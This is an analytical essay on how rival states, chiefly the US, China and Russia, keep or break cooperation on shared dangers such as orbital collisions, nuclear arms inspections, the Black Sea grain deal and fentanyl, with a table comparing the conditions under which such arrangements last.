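U.S. export controls on satellites also don't cover collision warnings, because the controls apply to hardware and design data, which a warning doesn't contain. Congress put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1999, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. Washington moved most of them to looser rules in 2014, but not for sales to China.

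Experts disagree about whether the amendment does any good. In Hart, Cheng and Weeden's *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (2025), Hart, a former space executive, argues that it has neither improved human rights nor slowed China's space programme, and that it pushed China to build its own station. Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, replies that Beijing planned its station in 1992, nearly 20 years before the amendment. Cheng is right about the dates and accurately lists the contacts the amendment permits, but Hart is more convincing on safety. A manager who must consult the FBI and notify Congress before a useful conversation may well decide not to have it, even when the law allows it.

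American law is only part of the explanation. Cheng cites a Chinese argument that "it is not for the weak to reveal to the strong", an objection that would apply to every American request for orbit data. The Chinese military also runs much of the country's space programme.

### The station that neither side could run alone

The United States has run a space station with Russia for more than 25 years, but has never tried to run one with China. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. In February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, President Joe Biden announced export controls that he said would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Russia's space agency, asked publicly who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe.

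The International Space Station kept operating. The new American export rules let officials consider licences for government space cooperation case by case. In March 2022 an American astronaut, Mark Vande Hei, landed in a Russian capsule with two Russian crewmates. In July NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crews, and Vladimir Putin dismissed the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Rogozin, the same day.

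Dependence probably explains this better than goodwill. The American side of the station generates most of its electricity, and Russian engines do most of the work of keeping it in orbit and steering it away from debris. The station had dodged tracked objects 40 times since 1999, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News*, and had to move again in 2025. Sanctions and the war ended cooperation where the partners could manage without each other. ESA dropped its joint Mars mission with Russia in 2022 and looked for another way to get its rover there.

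China and the United States do not share a space station. China has its own, so neither country would lose a spacecraft by ending contact with the other.

### China gets in touch

Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said that for years its contact with the Chinese space agency about close approaches was "extremely crude: emails and dropboxes". NASA would write that it expected a close approach and ask the Chinese not to move their satellite while it manoeuvred. Often nobody replied, and once the Chinese satellite moved anyway, luckily without harm.

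Both sides had complained about this silence. In late 2021 China told the UN that Starlink satellites had passed dangerously close to Tiangong. Washington replied that China had never contacted it about the satellites, and that they hadn't come close enough to pose a risk.

On 1 October 2025 China's space agency wrote to NASA first. According to Drew, it had noticed a possible collision and proposed that NASA hold still while China moved its satellite. Drew told a conference in Sydney the next day that this had never happened before and that his colleagues had celebrated. The message came during the trade war, eight days before Beijing widened its rare-earth controls. The Space Review reports that others at the conference had also found China more willing to coordinate.

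It is less clear why China sent the message. China might have become more concerned about safety in general, or it might have more to lose now that it is launching large fleets of satellites. Wanting to protect its own satellites would be enough to explain the message, and is probably the more reliable motive.

Companies also often lack contact details for one another. Josef Koller of Amazon's satellite project estimated that about 1,500 working satellites pass through its orbits, and that Amazon had contact details for the operators of only half of them. When his team telephoned one Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered thought the call was about an Amazon order. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, a Chinese company, said that his firm knew whom to call about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations. He wanted a code of conduct, while the Americans wanted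 only a list of contacts.

Washington has since moved towards restricting space cooperation with China. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, identified hundreds of NASA-supported publications that might break the Wolf Amendment. A 2026 NASA bill would also prohibit unauthorised cooperation with China, according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary. Neither targets collision warnings, but both give NASA officials more reason to be cautious about any email from China.

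The warning service is also changing. The US Commerce Department is building a civilian traffic system to help prevent collisions (Payload's *China Calls NASA On Orbital Conjunction*). A recent executive order removed "free for all" language from American space traffic policy, according to the National Law Review. If Washington started charging for basic warnings, some foreign operators might do without them, which would make American satellites less safe.

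### Why is there no ban on destructive tests?

In April 2022, five months after Russia's test, the United States pledged not to carry out tests that destroy satellites with missiles fired from the ground, sea or air. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a non-binding American resolution calling on all states to make the same pledge. By October 2023, 37 states had done so, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*.

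China and Russia voted against the U.N. resolution not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests, as did Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria (*U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*). India abstained. Of the four states that have shown they can destroy a satellite in such a test, only the United States supported the resolution.

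China and Russia objected that a commitment to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests left states free to build, keep and use the missiles. They prefer a treaty they first drafted in 2008, which would ban placing weapons in space. The United States replies that nobody could verify compliance with that treaty and that it would not restrict ground-launched missiles. Each side has proposed limiting what it needs least. The United States, for example, had already hit a satellite in 2008 with a missile-defence interceptor of a type it still deploys, so it lost little by giving up further tests.

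The United States depends more on satellites than any other country, and SpaceX alone operates more than two-thirds of those in low orbit, so being able to threaten satellites is useful to America's rivals. A ban on anti-satellite tests would weaken that threat, while a collision warning leaves it intact. The difficulty in agreeing on a ban is therefore similar to the one over American patrols off China. Detection and secrecy don't explain the failure, because everyone with a good radar would see a violation and no inspectors would be needed.

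All three countries are preparing to fight in orbit. In June 2026 a Chinese spaceplane released a small satellite that circled another Chinese satellite and headed back (The Straits Times, *US, China arm for space warfare*, 2026). In September the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States has weapons in orbit. In late October, according to the Reuters report that Cook describes, China tested part of an orbiting weapon, apparently without hitting anything or leaving debris.

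China may therefore be following the guideline against long-lived debris while it develops the weapons, which makes sense because it has a space station and plans to launch thousands of satellites. Russia has far fewer satellites to protect. Cook also cites German press reports that NATO intelligence expects Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite before the end of 2026. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage satellites of every country at once, and collision warnings would not help their operators.

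## How have sanctions and disputes ended, or bought, cooperation on a danger?

The United States kept sending collision warnings to Chinese satellite operators throughout the trade war and asked for nothing in return. Other cooperation on dangers has fared worse. Since 2022, Russia has left two arrangements over unrelated disputes, and China has stopped eight kinds of contact at once. In 2025, the United States used tariffs to try to gain cooperation, pressing China to do more about fentanyl, which was killing Americans.

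### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning long-range nuclear weapons ready for use. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The two countries also exchanged data on their forces twice a year and told each other about missile launches.

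Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, two years before the full-scale war in Ukraine. They began discussing a restart in mid-2021 but had not agreed on one when Russia invaded in February 2022. Western governments then imposed sanctions and closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and Washington broke off a separate dialogue with Moscow on strategic stability.

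In August 2022, Washington gave notice that it planned to inspect a Russian site under the New START treaty, and Moscow closed its sites to inspectors. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sanctions made it unreasonably hard for Russia to inspect American sites, according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022). Russia complained about visas and travel. American officials replied that the Russian inspectors had visas, that their aircraft had usable routes, and that they could also take commercial flights, according to Bugos's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (2023).

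Officials could have settled a dispute about flights and visas, and New START's commission planned to meet in Cairo in November to discuss inspections. Russia called off the meeting a day before it was due and said the decision came from "the political level" (Bugos (2023), in *Russia Suspends New START*). So the travel dispute was probably not the main obstacle.

On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty, which has no provision for suspension. He said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and France and Britain joined arms control talks. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia would not reverse the decision until Washington gave up its "hostile policy", above all over Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

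Moscow also cited American missile defences and its complaint that the United States had never properly shown that it had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use. These complaints were years old, and Russia had agreed to extend the treaty in 2021 despite them, so they do not explain the timing.

Russia's most substantial complaint was that Washington was asking to inspect bases that Ukraine had tried to hit with the help of American intelligence. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) called the request "openly cynical". Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022. Like Iraq in the 1990s, Russia had reason to fear that inspectors might pass on what they learned. But besides refusing inspections, Russia stopped the twice-yearly data exchange.

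Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that Washington would discuss strategic arms with Russia at any time, whatever else was happening between the two countries, although Washington had itself broken off their stability dialogue over the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry refused to treat arms control separately, calling it "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality".

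Heather Williams, an American arms control specialist, thought that Russia had probably tried to use New START as leverage to end American support for Ukraine, and had failed. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Polish institute PISM, took a similar view. Washington kept arming Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's warhead limit and to keep announcing missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Those notices reveal little and reduce the chance that Washington mistakes a test for an attack, so Russia had its own reasons to continue them.

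### Nothing binding in its place

New START expired on 5 February 2026 because the parties had used the one extension it allowed. The previous September, Putin had proposed that both sides observe its limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally replied.

American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China said the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first. Adding these issues got in the way of a deal, as Sebenius warned it could. Sanctions and the war had damaged the old treaty's inspections, but Washington's wish for a wider agreement was a bigger reason its limits were not replaced.

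Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. No inspector can check whether either side is complying.

The three presidents have since talked about nuclear weapons without agreeing on any limits. In Beijing in May, Trump told Xi that he wanted "denuclearization", and said afterwards that the response was very positive. The Chinese foreign minister's account of the summit did not mention nuclear arms control (Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026)). In September, the White House said that Trump had argued for three-way negotiations, but the Chinese account did not mention this (Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026)).

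On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met together in Shenzhen. Their declaration has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after oil products and the International Criminal Court (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). The three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with Washington alone or among the three (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)).

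Two signs are hopeful. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. American and Chinese officials have also met quietly this year, on the margins of larger meetings, to discuss American claims that China has tested nuclear weapons. These contacts might lead to something, but they are much weaker than the treaty that expired.

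### The grain deal

Russia's invasion shut Ukraine's Black Sea ports in February 2022 and threatened food supplies far from the war. In July the United Nations and Turkey brokered the Black Sea Grain Initiative, which let ships use three Ukrainian ports and a protected corridor. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN staff in Istanbul oversaw the traffic and inspected ships. To persuade Russia to sign, UN officials agreed in a separate three-year memorandum to help it export food and fertiliser (Maritime Professional).

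The corridor carried 32.9 million tonnes of food in just under a year, 58 per cent of it maize and 27 per cent wheat, according to *Russia's game with the West* (2023) by the Warsaw institute OSW. The ships made about 1,000 voyages and supplied 45 countries.

Russia first left the Black Sea grain deal in October 2022, after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol. Ships kept sailing with the approval of the other parties, and Russia returned within a week. It withdrew more slowly the second time. Until March 2023 the ports shipped more than three million tonnes a month on average. From April Russian inspectors held up ships, and in May they effectively closed one of the three ports. No new ship was allowed to join after 27 June, according to the United Nations (2023).

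Russia left the Black Sea grain deal for good on 17 July 2023. It wanted its state agricultural bank back on SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. It also wanted relief from sanctions on farm machinery and spare parts, and the reopening of a pipeline that carried Russian ammonia to Odesa. Traders told S&P Global (2023) that Russia was really responding to an attack on its bridge to Crimea. The attack may have strengthened its case for leaving, but Moscow had warned in May that it would end the deal after 17 July unless it got its terms (Interfax's *Black Sea grain deal to be terminated after July 17*).

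Russia's complaint about its exports was partly true. Western governments had exempted food from most sanctions, but banks, insurers and shipping firms were still wary of doing business with Russia, and the ammonia pipeline stayed shut. Yet OSW calculates that Russia exported about 60 million tonnes of grain in the year to June 2023, almost 30 per cent more than the year before. Russia rejected a UN compromise that would have reconnected a subsidiary of the bank to SWIFT.

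OSW, which is consistently critical of Moscow, thinks that Russia wanted to raise food prices and test Western unity over sanctions. The export figures support this explanation better than Russia's own, since sanctions had not stopped Russia from selling grain. But the deal was also weak because UN officials had promised to work for relief that only Western governments, banks and insurers could provide. In 2023 Russia also renewed the deal for only two months at a time, which let it make new demands at each renewal.

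Russia gained little by leaving the Black Sea grain deal. It declared parts of the sea unsafe and said it would regard the flag states of ships bound for Ukrainian ports as parties to the war. But Ukraine had pushed the Russian navy back from the western Black Sea, and in August 2023 it opened its own corridor along the Romanian and Bulgarian coasts. By early 2024 it was exporting about as much by sea as it had under the deal.

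### Eight channels over one visit

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Beijing regards the island as part of China and had warned her not to go. Three days later China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas.

| Channel | When contact resumed | What Washington gave |
|---|---|---|
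| Climate talks | After Xi met President Joe Biden in Bali, November 2022 | No specific concession |
| Counter-narcotics | Agreed November 2023; working group met January 2024 | Took a Chinese police laboratory off an export blacklist |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | No specific concession |
| Maritime safety meetings | April 2024 | No specific concession |
| Calls between regional commanders | September 2024 | No specific concession |
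| Return of migrants | Charter flight in mid-2024 | No specific concession |
| Legal help in criminal cases, and work against cross-border crime | Piecemeal, from early 2024 | No specific concession |

John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, tried to keep climate talks with China separate from the countries' other disputes. In September 2021 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told him that an oasis of climate cooperation would sooner or later turn to desert if the rest of the relationship was desert. After China suspended the talks, Kerry complained that it was punishing the whole world rather than the United States.

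China seems to have chosen channels that Washington valued more than Beijing did. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, kills many Americans and few Chinese, and Beijing had long suspected that talks on safety at sea made American patrols easier. It left trade off the list. Some of the cooperation was already weak. American officials had been complaining about poor Chinese help on drugs before Pelosi's trip, so both governments lost less from the suspension than one would expect from the length of the list.

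In the only clear exchange, the United States in effect lifted a human rights penalty in return for China's help with illegal drugs. In 2020 the US Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese police ministry's forensic science institute, citing abuses of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Chinese officials said the listing hampered their work on fentanyl. When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to resume drug cooperation, and Washington removed the institute from the list the next day.

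Beijing also asked for a concession on military contacts. In 2023 it refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, hold talks with his American counterpart while Li was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons, but Washington kept the sanctions. Xi dismissed Li that October for unrelated reasons. The next minister was not on the sanctions list, so the obstacle disappeared without either government giving way.

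The Taiwan dispute later interrupted nuclear arms control talks as well. The United States and China held one meeting in November 2023, and China ended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In May 2026 Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan, which Reuters put at 14 billion dollars, and called it "a very good negotiating chip".

### What did the fentanyl tariffs buy?

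Fentanyl is an unusual danger for rivals to cooperate on because most of the harm falls on one side, the United States. Chinese companies sell many of the chemicals that Mexican gangs use to make it. Beijing would gain little directly from stopping these sales, so if it acted, outside pressure would be a more plausible explanation than it would be for cooperation against an epidemic, which threatens both sides.

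Washington had already made one such bargain. In December 2018 Xi promised to control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and Trump postponed a tariff increase at the same meeting. China's new rule took effect in May 2019, and shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply. China had kept its promise, but the trade moved to precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug. Traffickers bought these in China and finished making the drug in Mexico.

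In February 2025 Trump put a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods under the emergency law, saying that Beijing had failed to stop the fentanyl trade. He doubled it in March. China replied that fentanyl was an American problem and retaliated with its own tariffs. But in July it put controls on two more precursors and on the nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, Washington halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent. On 10 November China began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. The Council on Foreign Relations called the wider deal a tariff détente and warned Washington not to mistake dealmaking for sound strategy.

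The timing suggests that the tariffs helped, but less than it first appears. A UN drug convention already obliged China to control the two precursors it listed in July 2025, because the UN's drug commission had added them in March 2024. China took 16 months to follow, compared with 30 months for three earlier precursors, which the commission listed in March 2022 and China controlled in September 2024. Tariffs may have cut the delay by about half, although the drug working group that Biden and Xi had revived could account for some of the difference. The 13 licences are stronger evidence that tariffs helped, since China announced them days after the tariff deal and aimed them at North America.

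The steepest fall in US overdose deaths came before the first fentanyl tariff, so the death counts do not support a large effect from the tariffs. About 110,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's provisional counts. In January 2026 the drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, with several colleagues, argued in *Science* that a fentanyl shortage probably explained much of the decline, and that Chinese action against precursors might have helped cause the shortage. If they are right, China did its most useful work well before the tariffs, around the time Washington was offering to take a laboratory off a blacklist. Better treatment and wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, may also have saved many lives.

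It is harder to tell whether China enforces its new rules. A licence requirement binds companies that apply for licences, but much of the trade runs through small brokers who advertise online and mislabel parcels, and a seller can switch to a related chemical that is not yet listed. Arrests and convictions would be better evidence, but few are public. The best-known case based on American information ended in November 2019, when a court in Hebei province convicted nine people of smuggling fentanyl to the United States.

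Coercion seems to have produced rules, and somewhat faster, but there is no clear evidence that it produced enforcement. This makes sense because Washington can read a published rule but cannot see how hard a provincial police force is working.

Rewarding a government each time it controls another chemical also gives it a reason to withhold the next control. China had already been rewarded for resuming cooperation that it had itself suspended.

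The tariff also proved a weak guarantee, because the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 removed the remaining 10 per cent. China then had no fentanyl tariff to avoid, though Washington could still use other tariffs. China's licence requirement had no end date, unlike its suspension of mineral controls in the same deal. Repealing the requirement would be a public breach, but weaker enforcement would be hard to detect.

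### Protest, leverage and decay

Cooperation ended in three different ways in these cases, and the differences affected how hard it was to restore.

China suspended several channels with the United States in August 2022, mainly to protest Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The visit had already happened, so Washington could not reverse it. This made the channels easier to reopen, because Beijing could decide that it had protested enough and wait for a summit. Most of them were working again within about two years. But when an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, the military talks that might have eased the crisis had been suspended for six months.

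Russia left the grain deal to gain leverage. Because it had specific demands, a mediator could offer a compromise, which is harder when a country leaves in protest. But a concession would have taught Russia that leaving worked, and refusing one meant the deal was not revived. This kind of leverage also weakens when the other side finds a substitute. Ukraine found one within weeks, but Washington has no substitute for inspectors inside Russian missile bases.

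When New START inspections were paused in March 2020, neither the United States nor Russia meant to end them. But the pause meant that either government could prevent inspections just by continuing to disagree about how to restart them, whereas before it would have had to break a routine in public. Russia did not announce a suspension of the whole treaty until almost three years after inspections stopped. A fixed restart date might have forced a decision earlier, before the invasion of Ukraine worsened relations.

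Decay, protest and leverage can be combined in one case. Putin's suspension began as decay, but his ministry presented it partly as a protest on principle, and his conditions on Ukraine made it leverage as well. This combination helps explain why the suspension was so hard to reverse. Washington could have solved a problem with visas, but it would not abandon Ukraine to get its inspectors back.

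## Which conditions did the lasting arrangements share?

American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's missile bases in March 2020 and never resumed. In May 2021 the two countries' navies met in Moscow, as usual, to review their rules on incidents at sea. The same two governments were on equally bad terms in both cases, so the difference probably lies in the arrangements. Seven conditions might explain why some arrangements between hostile states last:

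- **Equal exposure.** The danger threatens both sides about equally.
- **Unwanted harm.** Neither side has any use for the harm, or for the rival's fear of it.
- **Little revealed.** The information that the two sides share gives the rival little.
- **Visible compliance.** Each side can see for itself whether the other complies.
- **Specialists in charge.** Officers, doctors or engineers run the channel, apart from trade and political talks.
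- **Coercion elsewhere.** Neither side aims its economic pressure at the thing the arrangement covers.
- **Regular use.** The two sides use or review the arrangement often.

A question mark in the table means that the evidence could support the opposite answer.

| Arrangement | Outcome | Equal exposure | Unwanted harm | Little revealed | Visible compliance | Specialists in charge | Coercion elsewhere | Regular use |
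|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet rules at sea, from 1972 | Lasted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallpox campaign, 1967–77 | Succeeded | No? | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US–Russian space station | Lasted | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes |
| US collision warnings to China | Lasted | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| US–China disease work, 2003–17 | Lasted over a decade | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
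| US–China disease data, from 2020 | Broke down | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No? | No |
| US–China maritime talks, from 1998 | Repeatedly interrupted | No | No? | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes? | No? |
| New START inspections | Stopped after nine years | Yes | Yes | No | No? | Yes? | Yes? | Until 2020 |
| Black Sea grain deal | Ended after a year | No | No? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes |
| US–China action on fentanyl | Stopped and restarted | No | No? | Yes? | No? | No? | No | No? |
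| Ban on destructive satellite tests | China and Russia refused | No | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |

The most doubtful entries concern motives. For example, the grain deal's entry under unwanted harm is based on OSW's view that Russia wanted higher food prices.

### Who would suffer, and who would mind?

Soviet and American ships shadowed each other, but off China the Americans do most of the watching, and Beijing has repeatedly broken off the talks. This makes equal exposure seem important to whether an arrangement lasts. The strongest counterexample is the smallpox campaign, in which both superpowers paid to eradicate the disease in poorer countries, largely for prestige, though by 1967 it no longer circulated in either of their own. Equal exposure also doesn't guarantee that an arrangement will last, since New START's parties could destroy each other and still let the inspections lapse.

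Arrangements to prevent harm that neither side wants have a better record. Collision warnings and the proposed anti-satellite test ban both concern debris in the same orbits. The warnings have continued through the trade war, but Russia and China voted against the ban, which would have weakened a useful threat. Wallander, an American specialist on Russia, notes that Washington and Moscow rarely defined threats in the same way during the Cold War. The spread of nuclear weapons to other states was one of the few exceptions, and they cooperated seriously on it.

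Fentanyl is the strongest counterexample to this condition. Beijing had little stake of its own in stopping the trade, but it has kept the rule it adopted in 2019 as part of a tariff bargain. Its enforcement of later rules is much harder to confirm. Concessions can persuade a government to adopt a rule against a harm it doesn't mind, but the government then has little reason to make the rule work.

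### What does each side learn about the other?

Russia was more willing to share information that revealed little. After suspending New START in 2023, Russia still refused inspections of its bases but promised to keep announcing missile launches.

New START is also the strongest counterexample to the "little revealed" condition, because its inspections ran for nine years even though they showed each side a good deal about the other. The information was the same in 2022 as in 2012, but the war in Ukraine had made it more dangerous to reveal. An arrangement can therefore meet this condition when it is signed and fail it later, as the wider conflict changes what a rival could do with the information. American officials have long seen the problem. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* quotes the minutes of a 1988 meeting at which George Shultz, then secretary of state, said Washington would have to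 weigh how intrusive it wanted inspections to be against their effect on its own security.

When each side can see whether the other complies, as ships' crews can, neither has to trust the other's reports. No foreign government could see into Wuhan's laboratories in January 2020. But the smallpox campaign succeeded although Moscow hid the Aralsk outbreak for three decades. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow even promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons without any provision for checking, and by some estimates they took about 17,000 out of service.

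In both examples, cheating would have brought little benefit. Soviet doctors contained the Aralsk outbreak themselves. By 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, and Washington was as keen as Moscow to keep Soviet weapons out of the wrong hands. Visible compliance matters more when a state could gain a lot by cheating in secret, but it cannot make states want an agreement, as the failure to ban destructive satellite tests shows.

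### Who runs the arrangement, and what goes on around it?

Specialists sometimes protect a communication channel from their own government. In 1980 the US Navy considered postponing its review with the Soviets because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but a legal adviser persuaded it not to. In China in January 2020, by contrast, a virologist could publish the coronavirus genome only by bypassing officials.

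New START is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that specialists keep arrangements alive. It had professional inspectors and a standing commission, but Moscow's political leaders called off the commission's meeting. Beijing also cancelled calls between regional commanders in August 2022, although these were about as specialised as a channel can be. Specialists run a channel only for as long as their leaders let them. Leaders may leave a channel alone because it causes them no trouble, in which case specialist control would be partly a result of success.

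Arrangements seem more likely to last when coercion is kept away from their subject. The American grain embargo of 1980 had nothing to do with ships, and the American and Soviet navies continued their reviews. The Black Sea grain deal was tied to relief for Russian food and fertiliser exports, and Moscow left when it did not get all the relief it wanted. Military pressure followed a similar pattern. When NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles of that kind, but the Soviet navy attended its review with the Americans the next year.

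The space station is the strongest counterexample. It survived even though Washington aimed export controls at Russia's space programme in 2022, because the partners depended on each other and the rules allowed for licences. Sanctioned governments can also influence what sanctions affect. For example, Russia cited the West's 2022 sanctions over Ukraine as a reason to refuse inspections.

The navies' yearly meetings made it normal to raise complaints and answer them. The pandemic stopped New START's routine inspections, and they did not resume. This is useful evidence because the interruption was not caused by a quarrel. A quarrel usually ends the meetings and the cooperation at the same time, so one can't tell which failed first. However, the war in Ukraine began before the two sides had agreed on how to restart inspections, so it may be more to blame than the lost routine.

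Practice does not guarantee that an arrangement will last. The four parties to the grain deal inspected ships together for most of a year, and Russia still left. A channel can also work without much practice. NASA's contact with China's space agency barely functioned for years before the Chinese message of October 2025.

### Which conditions look necessary?

Equal exposure, visible compliance and coercion elsewhere all help, but each was missing from at least one arrangement that lasted. Other conditions can take their place, as prestige did in the smallpox campaign and mutual dependence did in the space station program.

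The other four conditions hold in all five lasting cases. Two of them, specialist control and regular use, are the most likely to be results of success rather than causes. When an arrangement fails, politicians take it over and the meetings stop, so it looks politicised and neglected afterwards, whatever caused the failure. The grain deal was also used regularly, but it failed.

That leaves "unwanted harm" and "little revealed" as the best candidates for necessary conditions. Every lasting arrangement in the table has both, and each of the six others lacks at least one. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because in three of the six (the maritime talks, the grain deal and fentanyl) the missing condition depends on a doubtful entry about motives. New START also had nine years of inspections without meeting the "little revealed" condition, which would count as a success under a different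 definition of "lasting". A more careful claim is that an arrangement that reveals a lot can work in calmer times but is unlikely to survive a serious conflict between its parties.

The list also needs testing on cases that did not help to produce it. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, studied three early Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation:

- **Open Skies.** In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, to show that neither was preparing an attack. Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later.
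- **The nuclear test moratorium.** Both sides stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, but they could not settle how to verify a ban, and Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.
- **NATO's nuclear weapons.** Between 1964 and 1966 Washington and Moscow agreed on terms that kept existing arrangements in Europe and denied West Germany a bomb of its own. This opened the way to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

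These cases fit the two candidate conditions fairly well. Open Skies would have revealed a great deal, especially about the more secretive Soviet Union. Moscow feared a West German bomb, and Washington did not want one either. The moratorium revealed little and concerned a danger both sides wanted to reduce, but it still collapsed, which supports the idea that visible compliance helps when a side could gain by cheating.

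McDonnell concludes that such cooperation does better when neither side thinks the other will gain an advantage, when leaders look years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Leaders' patience corresponds to the discount factor δ in the repeated game, but it is not among the seven conditions and is hard to judge from outside. McDonnell's example of impatience is the temptation to wreck a negotiation and publicly blame the other side.

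### What the case histories leave out

The table has only eleven cases, while seven conditions that can each be present or absent make 128 possible combinations. Many explanations would fit so few cases, especially since the conditions came from the same histories used to test them.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Historians mostly write about dramatic agreements and dramatic failures. Few write about the 1920 treaty that keeps the Arctic islands of Svalbard free of fortifications, because so little has gone wrong with it. Historians also don't hear about a joint safety measure that an official suggests and then drops on learning that a minister will never accept it. Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and makes them only a little more frequent than wars between states. Rivals must have passed up many more opportunities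 than that. If many of those also involved a shared danger and low exposure, the two conditions are much weaker predictors than they look in the table.

Even the record of signed agreements can mislead. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states mostly keep their treaties, but argues that this is often because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. For example, Washington would probably warn Chinese satellite operators about collisions even without an arrangement, to protect its own satellites. The shared conditions may therefore identify cases where cooperation was easy, rather than explain how rivals cooperate when it is hard.

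von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, put the question more exactly: do states comply because they signed, or because of whatever led them to sign? A reply the same year, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that the problem is real but argued that a treaty can do both, by attracting states that are already inclined to comply and then holding them to it. The naval agreement seems to have done both. Both navies wanted fewer collisions before they signed, and afterwards the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers because of complaints raised under it.

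The Cold War is also an imperfect guide to the present. Three of the five lasting arrangements in the table were between Washington and Moscow, which were near equals in arms and traded little with each other. Of the two that involved China, one is a warning service that Washington provides by itself, and the other decayed. No arrangement in the table that depends on steady effort from both Washington and Beijing has lasted to the present. Bialer (1989), an American scholar of Soviet politics, warned against "overlearning" from history when circumstances have changed sharply.

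### Linked deals in larger samples

Statistical studies can reduce some of these problems because they include many more cases and sometimes count the failures. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, including those that collapsed. He compared similar negotiations with and without an added trade offer from one side, and estimated that the offer raised the chance of an agreement by about 36 percentage points.

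Linked agreements also seem harder to break. In *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), Leeds and Savun followed 304 two-country alliances signed between 1816 and 1989, of which 105 ended in a violation. Alliances that also contained promises on other subjects, such as trade or borders, had a 62 per cent lower risk of violation at any given time. If states broke unlinked alliances at a rate of 5 per cent a year, for example, they would break about 40 per cent of them within ten years, but only about 17 per cent of linked ones.

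This appears to contradict McDonnell's advice that officials keep cooperation with a rival separate from other issues. But in the repeated game, linkage helps only when the wider relationship is steadier than the deal it supports, which is more likely among allies than among rivals. The alliance studies provide good evidence that linkage can strengthen a deal, but little evidence about whether it would do so during a trade war.

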